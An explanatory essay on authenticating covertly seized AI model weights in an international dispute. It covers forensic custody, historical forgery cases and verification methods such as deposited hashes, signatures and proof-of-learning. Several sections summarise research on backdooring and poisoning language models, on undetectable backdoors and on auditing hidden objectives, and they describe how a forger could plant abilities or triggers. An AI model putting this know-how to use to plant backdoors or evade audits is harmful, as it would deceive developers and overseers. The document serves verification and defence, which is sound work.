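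International courts can also use evidence that a state took unlawfully. In November 1946, after mines had damaged two British destroyers in the Corfu Channel, the British navy swept Albanian waters for mines without Albania's consent. A French naval officer attended as an observer, and the navy sent two of the mines to Malta for examination. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1949 that the sweep had violated Albania's sovereignty, but it still relied on the sweep's findings when it held Albania responsible for the explosions.

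Albania refused to pay compensation for more than 40 years. An accused state today might never accept a court's jurisdiction, and it could reject all the evidence over any gap in the custody log, even if its own courts would not. Other governments will also judge the evidence, so the capturing state should disclose each gap itself, with the hashes from before and after it.

### What a covert team can do

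Agents can carry out most of the routine in secret. They can label the drive, hash the files as they arrive, send the hash abroad for timestamping, seal the package and log each handover. The log can identify officers by number, with their names kept in a sealed list. Two officers can sign each entry, and a camera can record the packing. These precautions guard against mistakes and a single dishonest officer, but not against a forgery that the whole service supports.

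The agents cannot obtain the developer's signature, the accused state's seal or that state's permission. They probably cannot bring a neutral observer, as the British did at Corfu. They may also have to leave the original drives behind, where the developer can wipe them. Their service could still deposit an encrypted copy with a neutral custodian within days, without disclosing its contents. That copy would then be beyond the service's control long before its government made any accusation.

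## Alterations that a custody record cannot rule out

Hashes and seals cannot reveal whether someone forged a model before the first hash. Defendants in India and Turkey have said that someone forged or planted the digital evidence against them before investigators obtained it.

### The letters on Rona Wilson's computer

On 17 April 2018 police from the Indian city of Pune seized a laptop and several storage devices from Rona Wilson, a researcher. Prosecutors accused Wilson of instigating violence at a commemoration of the Battle of Bhima Koregaon that January and of joining a plot to kill the prime minister. Documents found on the laptop were important evidence for both charges.

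Wilson's lawyers hired Arsenal Consulting, an American digital forensics company run by Mark Spencer. The company worked from a copy of the police's forensic images. Spencer (2021), in *Report I*, concluded that an attacker had controlled the laptop for just over 22 months, until the day of the seizure, and had planted the ten most important documents on it. The attacker got in when Wilson opened a file sent from a co-defendant's email account. The file installed NetWire, a program for controlling a computer remotely.

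The ten documents were in a hidden folder. Windows normally gives a document an object identifier when somebody creates it or first opens it, but none of the ten had one. Word 2010 or 2013 had produced some of the most incriminating PDFs, but the newest version Arsenal could find on the laptop was from 2007. Traces of deleted files showed that the attacker had sent a compressed archive and an unpacking program renamed "Adobe.exe", extracted another document, and then deleted the archive and the program. Each of the ten documents appeared while the attacker was connected, usually for only a few minutes, and the last arrived eleven days before the seizure.

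Arsenal was working for the defence, but Spencer says that any competent examiner with the same images could repeat the main findings. Those findings depended on images of whole drives, including deleted data and a record of the computer's memory that Windows had saved to disk. If the police had copied only the ten documents, examiners could have found very little of this, even with perfect hashes. Agents who copy only a model's weights would have the same problem.

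India's National Investigation Agency (NIA), which took over the case, rejected the report. One of its officials said the police laboratory had found no sign that evidence had been planted, according to NewsClick's *Forensic Report Finds Malware Use to Plant Evidence Against Jailed Activists*. In a court statement quoted by Rediff (2021), the agency argued that Arsenal had no standing in the case and that disputed facts were a matter for the trial. Its lawyer also asked how the defence could send copies of evidence to an American laboratory during the proceedings, The Hindu reported.

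The custody also had faults. Wilson's lawyer complained that officers had used the laptop during the search, and the government replied that a forensic expert had operated it for ten minutes. The police did not finish imaging its drive until 8 October, almost six months after the seizure. But better handling would not have addressed Arsenal's main finding, which concerned documents that reached the laptop before the police seized it.

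No trial has tested that finding. The Bombay High Court released Wilson on bail in January 2025 after more than six years in jail, according to Rediff's *HC grants bail to Rona Wilson, Sudhir Dhawale in Elgar Parishad case* (2025). Bar and Bench reported that the court hearing the case had still not framed charges in early 2026.

### The Sledgehammer discs

In 2010 the Turkish newspaper *Taraf* described Sledgehammer, an alleged 2003 military plot to overthrow the government. One of its journalists gave prosecutors several CDs containing the plans. Investigators later found similar files on a hard drive at a naval headquarters and on a flash drive at a defendant's home. In September 2012 a court convicted 325 people.

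Arsenal had already examined the discs. Balyoz Davası ve Gerçekler's *New evidence of forgery in the Sledgehammer case* (2012), from a blog run by the lead defendant's family, quotes Arsenal's conclusion that somebody had forged the dates of at least 76 documents. The documents were supposedly last saved in 2003, but they referred to the Calibri typeface and to a file structure that Microsoft introduced with Office 2007. According to Boston University, Arsenal's staff checked this by testing the versions of Office in use in 2003. The forgers had apparently saved the files in an older format without removing every trace of the newer software.

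The trial court replied that a document burned to a CD in 2003 would appear to have been saved in 2007 once it had been used on a computer with Office 2007 (quoted in Hürriyet Daily News, *Evidence in Balyoz case not fabricated, court announces*). This explanation is weak because opening a file on a finished disc does not rewrite the disc, and prosecutors said these discs were burned in a single session in 2003. The court also suggested that the defendants had created some of the contradictions themselves in case they ever faced trial, but that reasoning would let an accuser treat any sign of forgery as further evidence of guilt.

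Yargıtay (2021), Turkey's supreme court of appeals, recounts what happened next. In June 2014 the Constitutional Court found the trial unfair, partly because the judges had accepted all of the prosecution's expert reports and none of the defence's. At the retrial, experts found that somebody had loaded files onto the naval hard drive in six batches, out of date order, from a computer whose clock was wrong. The retrial court ruled that two of the discs were definitely forgeries and strongly suspected that the other digital evidence was forged too. One disc included a genuine document with altered dates. A machine had written the labels on both discs by copying letters from an officer's notebook.

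The retrial court also decided that finding the files at the naval headquarters or in a defendant's home was not enough to show that they belonged to the defendants. If somebody could smuggle secret papers out of a guarded military archive, somebody could also have smuggled false ones in. An accused state could make the same argument about a model found on its developer's server.

The court acquitted 236 defendants in March 2015, but prosecutors appealed seven of the acquittals. The appeals court overturned these seven in 2021 based on voice recordings from a 2003 military seminar rather than the disputed files, Turkish Minute reported. Six of the seven defendants received prison sentences in 2023, which became final in April 2025, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey’s top court sentences 3 former judges in controversial coup trial*. Because there was other evidence, proof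 that the files were forged had not cleared everybody. Similarly, a developer might have broken an agreement even if the model presented as proof was a fake.

### Substituting another model

Edwards, McCullough and colleagues (2022), in *On Exploring the Sub-domain of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Model Forensics*, list explanations to consider when a model misbehaves. Somebody may have replaced it, altered it gradually or made it malicious from the start, or a software update may have unintentionally changed its behaviour. An accused state could adapt most of these explanations.

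The accused party could first allege that the capturing state had swapped in another model. If that model was public, the swap would have taken almost no effort, but examiners could expose it by comparing the tensor hashes with those of published models. Edwards and colleagues recommend that developers keep hashes of their genuine models offline for this comparison, but an accused developer could omit the forbidden model's hashes.

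A capturing state could instead present an unreleased model of its own, which would match no public hash. Doing so would show its rival and several laboratories how its own developers build models. The architecture and tokenizer might also reveal the substitution, and so might statistical tests of shared origin if the state's developers had published related models.

### Retraining a published model

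A more careful forger would start with a model the accused developer had openly released, train it further until it had a forbidden ability, and then present it as a secret model. Its architecture and tokenizer would match the developer's other work.

The computation is cheap. DeepSeek (2024), in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, said that the main stage of training V3, on 14.8 trillion tokens, took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about $5.3 million at $2 an hour. Computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens, so training the model on another 100 million would take

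10⁸ ÷ (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 1/148,000

of that, or about $36 at the same rate. Staff, data and failed attempts would cost much more, but still very little for a state.

Examiners can detect this kind of forgery by comparing weights. They subtract each tensor of the published model, W₀, from the matching tensor of the seized one, W, and calculate

d = ‖W − W₀‖ ÷ ‖W₀‖

where ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For two unrelated tensors of similar size, d is about √2, or 1.41. After light retraining it is usually a few per cent or less. A forger could disguise the similarity by reordering the model's internal units, so examiners would also need tests that allow for reordering.

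The differences can also show what the extra training added. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) found that the largest patterns of change corresponded to newly learned behaviour. Monitoring those patterns stopped up to 100% of attempts to use hidden triggers, with a false-alarm rate below 1.2%. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder and colleagues, 2025) found that, in models with 1 to 32 billion weights, the way a model processed unrelated text revealed the subject of its extra training. But these traces mostly disappeared when the extra training also included ordinary text, so a careful forger might leave few of them. Both methods require the original model for comparison.

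Neither method identifies who did the retraining, and the accused developer could have secretly retrained its own published model. A timestamp may help if it shows that the seized copy existed before the developer released the original, because then nobody could have made the copy from the public download.

### Small edits to genuine weights

The accused state might admit that the weights came from its developer but claim that the capturing state added the incriminating ability before taking the first hash. This claim is harder to check because there may be no published original to compare against. The edit could also be too small for ordinary performance tests to detect. In *PoisonGPT*, Mithril Security (2023) changed one fact in a published model with six billion weights, and the model's accuracy on a standard test changed by only 0.1 percentage points.

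Earlier checkpoints would help here. In one step of training, the Adam optimizer usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate, η, a setting that the training log should record. Over k steps, the change in a weight w should therefore be no more than roughly

|change in w| ≤ k × η

With a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and 1,000 steps between checkpoints, the limit on each weight's movement is 0.01. If many weights moved further, either somebody changed them outside the recorded run or the log is wrong. A forger who knew about this test could keep each change below the limit.

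The optimizer state allows a stricter test. If examiners have the training data, they can restart training from the earlier checkpoint and check whether the result is close to the later one. They can also check whether the optimizer's two running averages fit the weights, since editing only the weights would leave the averages from the unedited model. However, those averages mainly reflect the last few dozen to few thousand steps, depending on the settings. A forger with a complete checkpoint could also resume training on new data, which would produce a matching optimizer state.

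Examiners without an earlier version can still search the model for signs of unusual training. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the goal, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. The exercise tested only one model, with a deliberately planted goal. Finding such a goal also would not show whether the developer or the capturing state had put it there.

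### Hidden triggers

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a particular phrase or pattern, called a trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors by adding only 250 documents to the training data. This worked on models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. In the main experiments, the trigger only made the models produce gibberish, which is much easier than teaching them a forbidden skill.

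The accused state could use this result to argue that an outsider had slipped a few hundred documents into its developer's training data, and that the developer had then unknowingly trained the trigger into the model. In that case, every checkpoint, log and optimizer state would be genuine, so comparing them would reveal nothing wrong.

Examiners would also want to know how the capturing state found the trigger. If its agents found the phrase in the developer's own test records, that would be evidence against the developer. If they could not explain how they knew the phrase, other governments would reasonably suspect them of planting the trigger.

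### Why no test can certify that weights are clean

The accused state might demand proof that nobody had put a backdoor in the seized model. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed that no general test can provide this proof if certain standard assumptions in cryptography are correct. In their scenario, a customer pays somebody else to train a model that sorts inputs into categories. The dishonest trainer keeps a secret key, which can be used to change the model's answer by slightly altering almost any input.

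They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test T can distinguish a backdoored model from an honestly trained one:

|Pr[T accepts an honest model] − Pr[T accepts a backdoored model]| ≤ ε

Pr means probability, and ε is a number the trainer can make extremely small by using a longer key. "Efficient" excludes tests that would take impractically long, such as trying every possible key.

One of the paper's two main results covers examiners who can query the model but not see its weights, and it assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. The trainer adds to the model a hidden check that activates when part of the input is a valid signature on the rest. Finding such an input without the key would require forging a signature. The method works with any model, but an examiner who could read the weights might notice the added check.

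The other result covers examiners who have all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of model in which the trainer picks the first layer at random and trains only the last. A dishonest trainer instead draws the first layer's numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. Distinguishing them from truly random numbers would require solving a problem called continuous learning with errors, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. The paper gives a similar result for a small neural network, based on a different assumption.

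If a laboratory's test certifies 99% of honestly trained models as clean, then by the inequality above it must also certify at least 99% − ε of the backdoored ones. A test that certified noticeably fewer would be the efficient test that the theorem rules out. The laboratory's certificate would therefore be almost no evidence that a model lacks such a backdoor, even if many laboratories repeated the test.

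The theorem has limits that matter in a dispute over seized weights. Its result for examiners with full access does not cover large language models trained in the usual way. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis et al., 2024) extends the idea to deeper networks, but its method relies on a form of program scrambling that is far too slow for practical use. The dishonest party in the original result also controls training from the start, whereas a capturing state would probably start with finished weights. Most importantly, the examiners in the theorem have no clean copy. If the developer had deposited a hash of the model before the capture, even an undetectable backdoor added later would change the hash.

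*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows how to remove backdoors from certain simple kinds of model without finding them first. This would help someone who wanted to use a suspicious model safely, but it would not reveal whether the original had a backdoor or who put it there.

### False records around genuine weights

A forger could also leave the weights alone and fabricate the records that accompany them. A false training log could make a permitted model appear forbidden by overstating the computation used to train it, and a false instruction file could suggest that the developer had built the model for attacks. Writing these records would take almost no effort. The altered document on the Sledgehammer disc was a forgery of this kind, a real paper whose dates somebody had changed.

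Examiners can check whether the records are physically possible. Suppose a log says that a developer trained a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens in 30 days, using 2,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. By the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D, the training needed about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. Even without a moment's interruption, the chips could have performed only

2,000 × 10¹⁵ × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁴

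so at least one figure in the log must be false. Examiners can also look for software versions that did not exist on the stated dates, as Arsenal did in Turkey, and compare earlier checkpoints with the logged results.

A competent forger would run the same checks before releasing the files. It is harder to fake records held by other people, such as a chip supplier's invoices, an electricity company's meter readings or a cloud provider's bills. There seems to be no published error rate for detecting forged training logs, so a laboratory should say which checks a log passed without estimating the probability that it is genuine.

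### What a forger could fake cheaply

The table compares the cost of faking several claims about a seized model.

| Claim | What the forger would need | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The model helps with a forbidden task | A published model and some extra training | Low |
| The model has a trillion weights | A smaller model padded with copied or useless weights | Low |
| The developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, according to a log | A false log | Very low |
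| The model performs as well as the best models in the world | A training run of similar quality, or somebody else's model | Very high, unless the forger already has such a model |
| Checkpoints show months of steady improvement | A similar training run, or genuine checkpoints | Very high without genuine checkpoints |

A forbidden behaviour is therefore weak evidence on its own. Large-scale training is much harder to fake, because the result has to perform well. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, estimated how a model's average error in predicting text, L, depends on its number of weights, N, and training tokens, D:

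L ≈ 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

A formula that predicts a model's error from its size and training tokens gives an error of about 1.94 for a model with 100 billion weights after one trillion tokens, and 1.85 after fifteen trillion. A laboratory could measure that difference. However, other researchers have since revised the formula's constants, and it describes one company's models and data, so it can't give a precise token count for another developer's model. A forger could also raise test scores with little computation by training on the test questions or distilling a stronger model. Examiners should therefore use new questions on many subjects and treat the result as a rough estimate of the computation used in training.

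*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) projected that the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. Few states would spend that much just to frame a rival, but a capturing state whose own companies train such models would already have suitable weights. Strong performance therefore shows only that somebody paid for the training. It would be more convincing evidence if the capturing state had no advanced AI developers of its own and no ally willing to lend it a model.

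## Tying the copy to its developer without trusting the capturing state

If other governments don't trust the capturing state's custody record, that state needs evidence that the developer created and that outsiders can check independently. Leaked email is the best-tested example. Journalists often get it from thieves or political enemies, without a proper custody record, but they can still show that many of the messages are genuine.

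### Signatures in leaked email

Many mail servers sign outgoing messages with DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), which providers introduced to stop spammers from forging senders' addresses. The sending server uses its domain's private key to sign the text and most of the headers, which include the sender, recipient and route. The receiving server uses the domain's published key to check that the message came from the domain and that nobody has changed the signed parts.

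The signature stays in the message after delivery, so anyone with a copy can check it years later, however many people have handled the message. In *Ok Google* (2020), the cryptographer Matthew Green complained that an anti-spam tool had accidentally become a lifelong guarantee of authenticity. WikiLeaks published the result of the signature check for each email stolen from John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign. Google used one key from 2012 to 2016 and then retired it, but other people had archived the public half, so an expert could still verify a 2015 email in 2020.

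### The Hunter Biden laptop data

In December 2019 the FBI took a laptop from a Delaware repair shop whose owner said that Hunter Biden, Joe Biden's son, had left it there. Copies of its data passed among Joe Biden's political opponents before the 2020 presidential election, and *The Washington Post* obtained one in 2021. That copy's chain of custody was very poor, because people other than Hunter Biden had repeatedly opened and copied the data over nearly three years, and somebody had added six folders in September 2020.

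The Washington Post asked Green and another security expert, Jake Williams, to examine the drive independently. According to its article *2 experts used email headers to determine veracity* (2022), they verified nearly 22,000 of almost 129,000 emails. They found no clear evidence of tampering, but they could not reach a firm conclusion about most of the drive because careless handling had damaged files that might have revealed any.

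The other 107,000 emails may still be genuine, because some mail services sign inconsistently or not at all, and a signature can fail for technical reasons. One expert verified only 1,828 emails, while the other solved a technical problem and verified nearly 22,000. The test cannot show whether an email without a usable signature is genuine or forged, so the newspaper also looked for outside confirmation. Swedish government records, for example, supported emails about an office that Hunter Biden had rented.

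The signatures authenticated individual messages but not the rest of the drive, for which an earlier copy was more useful. In November 2022 CBS News published an examination of data that the shop's owner had given to federal investigators in 2019, and its experts found no evidence of tampering. Some versions that circulated later appeared to contain data added after April 2019. Similarly, a valid signature on a model's weights would not authenticate an unsigned training log in the same folder.

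### The claim that somebody stole or broke the key

A DKIM signature shows that somebody used the domain's private key, so the usual way to deny a signed email is to claim that a forger had the key. Some emails on the drive came from Burisma, a Ukrainian energy company that had employed Hunter Biden. The experts thought these were probably authentic but warned that hackers who had stolen Burisma's key could have forged them. The warning was reasonable because *The New York Times* had reported in January 2020 that Russian military intelligence had hacked the company.

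About 16,000 of the verified emails came through Google, which probably protects its keys much better than Burisma did. But in *Ok Google*, Green pointed out that even Google was unlikely to give its email signing keys its strongest protection, and that attackers might already have old keys.

A forger may be able to work out a weak signing key without stealing it. In 2012 Zachary Harris found that Google was signing email with 512-bit RSA keys, which an attacker could break in hours on rented computers. He used them to forge messages from Google's founders. In *DKIM was introduced at a very unlucky time*, robin (2026) reported that dozens of domains still used trivially weak keys, which date from a fault in Debian, a version of Linux, that reduced the number of possible keys to 32,768. In *A 2008 Debian Crypto Bug Still Lets Anyone Forge Email*, Faisal (2026) put the count at 96 of the million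 most popular domains.

Stronger keys can also weaken with age. In September 2026, TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* described a practical attack on 1,024-bit RSA, a key length some providers adopted after 2012. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that 2,048-bit and larger keys were still secure, although TechSpot said the technique lowered their estimated security in some uses. The weaknesses Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December will probably encourage more denials.

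An independent timestamp is the best answer to such claims. If it shows that a signed message existed in 2019, an attack that became practical in 2026 does not explain the signature. Timestamps also limit a proposal Green made to protect people from blackmail. He wanted Google to replace its signing keys regularly and publish the old private keys. Anyone could then forge old emails, so the signatures on stolen ones would become worthless as evidence. He conceded that a thief who had timestamped an email before Google published the key could still prove it was genuine.

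### Hashes deposited during training

A developer could make its model files much easier to authenticate by depositing their hashes with an outsider before any dispute. Such a deposit is called a commitment. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed monitoring large training runs with a system that would produce these commitments. Shavit's aim was to help governments detect forbidden training, but the same records could also be used to authenticate captured files.

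1. At random moments, built-in software on an AI chip briefly pauses it and hashes the part of the model in its memory. If the times were predictable, the developer could swap in harmless weights just beforehand.
2. The chip stores the hash where only that software can write, or signs it and sends it to a server that the other side trusts.
3. The developer keeps a training transcript, which consists of the settings, the training data in order, and checkpoints. It gives inspectors hashes of the transcript.
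4. Inspectors choose chips at random and examine them for tampering. For every hash they find on a chip, the developer has to produce a transcript that accounts for it.

Inspectors could check a sample of chips rather than every one. Suppose a developer with 100,000 chips carried out a forbidden run of about 10²⁵ operations, and each chip recorded a hash every ten days on average. Shavit calculated that about 770 chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days. He estimated that an agency would need about 232 inspectors to monitor ten million chips worldwide for runs of that size, compared with the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

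When a state presents a seized copy, examiners hash it and search the deposited list for that hash. A match would be nearly conclusive evidence that the depositor had that exact file by the date of the deposit. The examiners would not need to trust the agents who seized the copy or their custody log.

The agreement should require the developer to deposit a hash of every checkpoint it saves, and preferably of each tensor, so that a copy can still be matched if its file format changes. The chips' hashes are a poor index because each covers only part of a model at a random moment, and a saved checkpoint may come from a slightly different moment. The developer may want to mix a secret random number into each hash so that rivals cannot recognise its files. But then nobody could test a seized copy without the number, and an accused developer would have little reason to reveal it, so a neutral custodian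 could hold it instead.

A matching hash does not show that the developer trained the model, since the developer could have deposited the hash of a model it had downloaded. The training transcript should show whether the developer trained it. The accused state might also say that intruders deposited the hash. This would be hard to believe if the developer had reported its hashes for months without complaint and inspectors had compared them with the chips' own records.

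If the list contains no match, the developer may have hidden the training run, or somebody else may have made the file. A likelihood ratio measures how well a finding distinguishes between two such explanations:

LR = P(no match | the developer hid the run) ÷ P(no match | somebody else made the file)

A developer hiding a run would not deposit its hashes, and a forger's file would not be on the list either. A missing entry is therefore almost certain in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the absence does not favour either side.

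Chip inspections might help. If a chip held a hash that no transcript explains, that would be evidence of a hidden run, although examiners would still have to connect the run to the seized file. Shavit considers a developer's refusal to explain a hash a sign of guilt, like refusing to cooperate with a financial audit. That is fair if the agreement requires an explanation. But training could leave no record on older chips, which may lack the necessary security features, or on chips that would have to be exempt because they do other scientific work.

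### A developer's signature on the files

A developer's computers may automatically sign each checkpoint they save, much as a mail server signs email. If they do, a covert team could copy the small signature file along with the weights and have strong evidence of their origin. To rely on the signature, examiners would need independent evidence that the public key belonged to the developer when the checkpoint was signed, such as an archived copy of the key or a certificate from a company that had verified who owned it.

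The claim that somebody stole the signing key is more plausible here than with most email, because the capturing state's agents were inside the developer's network. Some developers keep signing keys in a device that never releases them, which prevents intruders from copying the keys, but intruders might still be able to make the device sign a forged file.

Requiring the developer's system to record every signature in an outside, public log would protect better against forgery. A forged signature would either be missing from the log or have an entry dated after the agents broke in. An entry from months before the operation would be convincing, provided the agents were not already inside the network at that time. Without a log, a timestamp on the signature would offer similar protection.

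Examiners should also find out what the developer used the key for. A company might sign every model that passes its security checks, including ones it downloaded from competitors. A signature from a key that only the training system used would be much stronger evidence that the developer had made the model.

A developer worried about theft could copy Green's idea and publish its old private keys at regular intervals. Anyone could then sign a forged checkpoint with one of them. A capturing state should therefore timestamp the signature as soon as it has the files, before the developer can publish the key.

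### Comparing the copy with the developer's live service

If the developer made no deposit or signature but offered the model to customers, other people may have kept the model's answers. Researchers have developed ways to use such answers to check whether a company is running the model it promised, relying on a copy of the weights that the checker trusts. In a dispute over a seized model, examiners could use much the same calculation to check the seized weights against recorded answers they trust.

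*DiFR* (2025) tests whether a provider followed an agreed specification. Under the null hypothesis, H₀, the provider followed it, and any differences from the checker's own results are harmless numerical noise between machines. Under the alternative, H₁, the provider departed from it, for example by using other weights or storing them less precisely. The specification also includes the settings that control how randomly the model picks each token, and the seed, a number that determines the sequence of random choices.

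The checker runs each recorded question and answer through the trusted model and computes the tokens the model would have predicted. It then calculates a statistic, S, that measures how far the recorded answers diverge from those predictions. If S is too large, the checker rejects the null hypothesis, H₀. For a seized copy, H₀ would be that the copy's weights produced the recorded answers.

Examiners may reject the right model because of ordinary noise, or accept the wrong one because it behaves similarly. If they allow more divergence, they make the first mistake less often and the second more often. The accused state would mainly worry about wrongly accepted copies, so a laboratory should report both error rates and set its divergence threshold before it sees the seized model's results.

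Outsiders would seldom have recorded the seed, but examiners could still compare the seized model with another candidate. For every recorded token, xₜ, they would calculate the probability that each model gave it, and add up the differences:

ln LR = Σ [ln p_seized(xₜ) − ln p_other(xₜ)]

If the seized model averaged an advantage of 0.02 per token, ln LR over 1,000 tokens would be 20. The recorded text would be about 485 million times as probable under the seized model as under the other one. That would be overwhelming evidence against the other model, but not against a closer relative, such as a checkpoint saved a day later. Examiners should include close relatives in the comparison if they have them. They would also need the developer's sampling settings and standing instructions, because both change the probabilities.

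*TOPLOC* (2025) has the service save, along with the text, a compact encoding of some of the model's internal calculations as it answers. A checker can later compare these with the calculations of another copy. The encoding takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, so a billion tokens would need about 8 gigabytes. The method tolerates differences in hardware. In the researchers' experiments, it detected changes to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision with 100% accuracy and no false positives.

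A test that makes no errors in n independent trials could still have a true error rate as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 1,000 trials without an error, for example, the rate could be as high as 0.3%. This limit applies to a disputed case only if the trials resemble it, and a model that a state forged specifically to pass the test could be harder to detect than an ordinary change of settings.

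The developers of *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a reasoning model, used TOPLOC during training to check answers generated on computers they did not control. Checking an answer was up to 100 times faster than generating it. They could also check a random sample instead of every answer, since the computers' operators did not know which answers would be checked.

For a seized model, the recordings' value as evidence depends on who made them. If the capturing state supplied them, its rival would say that the state had questioned the seized model and presented the answers as the developer's. Timestamped conversations kept by customers in other countries would be much better evidence. A forger could also train a model on the recordings until it assigned them high probability, so the examiners should use some that the capturing state could not have obtained.

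Neutral examiners could instead query the developer's service themselves, but the developer could switch models after an accusation. If the developer had used a forbidden model only internally, outsiders would have no recorded outputs to compare with the copy's.

### Checking training records against the weights

Training records can link a model to the process that produced it. In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, a way for a developer to show that it trained a model. Shavit describes the procedure.

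1. During training, the developer saves full checkpoints, k steps apart. It also records the settings and which data it used at each step.
2. The examiner checks that the starting weights look random.
3. The examiner selects several pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, Wᵢ and Wᵢ₊ₖ. For each pair, they start from Wᵢ and repeat the k steps of training with the recorded data, which gives a new set of weights, W′ᵢ₊ₖ.
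4. The examiner accepts the pair if ‖Wᵢ₊ₖ − W′ᵢ₊ₖ‖ < ε, where ε is a small tolerance for noise between machines.

Repeating a random sample of training segments costs far less than repeating the whole run. If the records divide training into 1,000 equal segments and the examiner repeats ten, that takes 1% of the original computation, or about $53,000 for the main stage of DeepSeek-V3's training. But if 20 of the segments were false, ten random checks would miss all of them about 82% of the time.

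Other researchers soon found ways to produce false records that passed the original procedure. The tolerance is a weakness because a forger may be able to invent checkpoints so close together that the repeated training always lands within ε of the next one. Shavit noted in 2023 that the existing procedures were still heuristics, with no proof that they were secure.

Shavit also wanted to catch developers who lied about their own models, which is harder. Such a developer knows the true history of the run and may be willing to spend more on faking that history than the training cost. It could present one long, forbidden run as several short, permitted ones, each supposedly starting where the last one ended. Rules could prevent this by requiring every run to start from random weights that a known program generates from a short seed, so that examiners could generate the same weights themselves.

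As another safeguard, the developer can deposit a hash of its settings and training data before training starts. It cannot know then what weights the run will produce, so it cannot invent a history to fit them. Shavit saw no obvious way to extend this to reinforcement learning in which the model generates its training data during the run.

If a capturing state resumed training from a stolen checkpoint and kept accurate records, every segment of those records would pass verification. The records would show how the model was trained but not who trained it. To connect the records to the developer, examiners would need something like a deposit the developer made before the theft.

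### Testing what data the developer used

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduces further checks on a developer's account of its training data. One requires the developer to commit to a random seed before training, in a way that examiners can verify, which limits its freedom to choose convenient random values afterwards.

Another uses the fact that a model temporarily becomes unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on. Given checkpoints from before and after a segment of training, examiners could calculate for a passage x

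Δ(x) = L(x, before) − L(x, after)

where L is the model's error in predicting the passage. If x was in the segment's data, Δ should usually be larger than for similar passages that the developer did not use. If the log lists thousands of passages that show no such advantage, it is probably wrong. Because the effect is temporary, the checkpoints have to be close to the segment in question.

In their experiments, Choi and colleagues caught a wide variety of attacks, including all those then known from research on proof-of-learning. But other attacks may have appeared since 2023, and a state would have the time and motive to look for them.

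Showing that a developer used the listed data is easier than showing that it used nothing else. As *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) points out, a developer could train on private data first and on the declared data afterwards. Examiners could rule this out most thoroughly by repeating every segment of training from the random initial weights, but that would mean repeating the whole run.

Developers may also be reluctant, for commercial reasons, to hand over checkpoints and training data. Shavit suggests checking them on an isolated set of computers that both sides trust. Even if a developer agreed to this, an authentic record of a permitted run would show that it had trained the permitted model but would not rule out that it had also trained the seized one.

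### Testing whether two models share an origin

Examiners can learn something from a developer's published models even if the developer refuses to help. Training normally starts from random weights, and further training usually leaves a model detectably similar to the original. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu et al., 2025) presents statistical tests based on this similarity.

The null hypothesis is that the two models are independent, meaning their developers started from separate random weights. To test it, examiners can use the fact that the units inside a layer have no natural order. If they shuffle the units and adjust their connections to match, the model will give the same answers as before.

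If two models are independent, any similarity between unit 17 in one and unit 17 in the other is a coincidence, so a shuffled copy should look about as similar as the original. If one model came from the other, the matching units are usually still in the same places, and shuffling destroys the match. Examiners make many shuffled copies and calculate

p = (1 + number of shuffled copies at least as similar as the original) ÷ (1 + number of shuffled copies)

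If none of 999 copies is as similar to the other model as the original is, p is 0.001. This is the probability of finding at least that much similarity if the two models were independent. It is not the probability that they are independent, which also depends on the other evidence.

Zhu and colleagues tried three tests on 21 published models that all had the same design as Meta's Llama-7B. Public documentation showed which of the 210 possible pairs were really related. Two of the tests produced a result for each of the model's 32 layers and combined them by Fisher's method:

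X = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p₃₂)

Many slightly surprising results can together be very strong evidence. If every layer had a p-value of 0.05 and the layers' results were independent, the combined p-value would be about 10⁻¹⁴.

Zhu and colleagues also compared the models' next-token predictions but could not get a meaningful p-value from them, because shuffling a model's units does not change its predictions and every shuffled copy therefore gets the same score as the original. They also devised a more general test in case a forger had shuffled the units, and found that it too distinguished related models from independent ones in practice.

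Like simpler comparisons of weights, these tests could show that a seized model came from one the accused developer had released, but not who had trained it since. Even an extremely small p-value would not help, because neither side would dispute the shared origin.

A match with an unreleased model would be much more informative, since only the developer or someone who stole the model could have had the weights. Examiners might get such a match without the developer's help if the capturing state timestamped its copy before the developer had released any related model, and the developer later released a closely related one. The capturing state could still have added the forbidden ability before the timestamp.

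### What the accused state has to provide

| Method | What examiners need from the accused state or its developer | Likely reply to a match |
|---|---|---|
| Deposited hashes | Hashes of its checkpoints, deposited before the dispute, and any secret number mixed into them | Intruders made the deposit |
| Developer's signature | A signature on the files and a public key known to be the developer's | Somebody stole the key |
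| Output matching | A service that outsiders used and recorded before the seizure, and preferably its settings | The recordings are false, or another version of the model fits them equally well |
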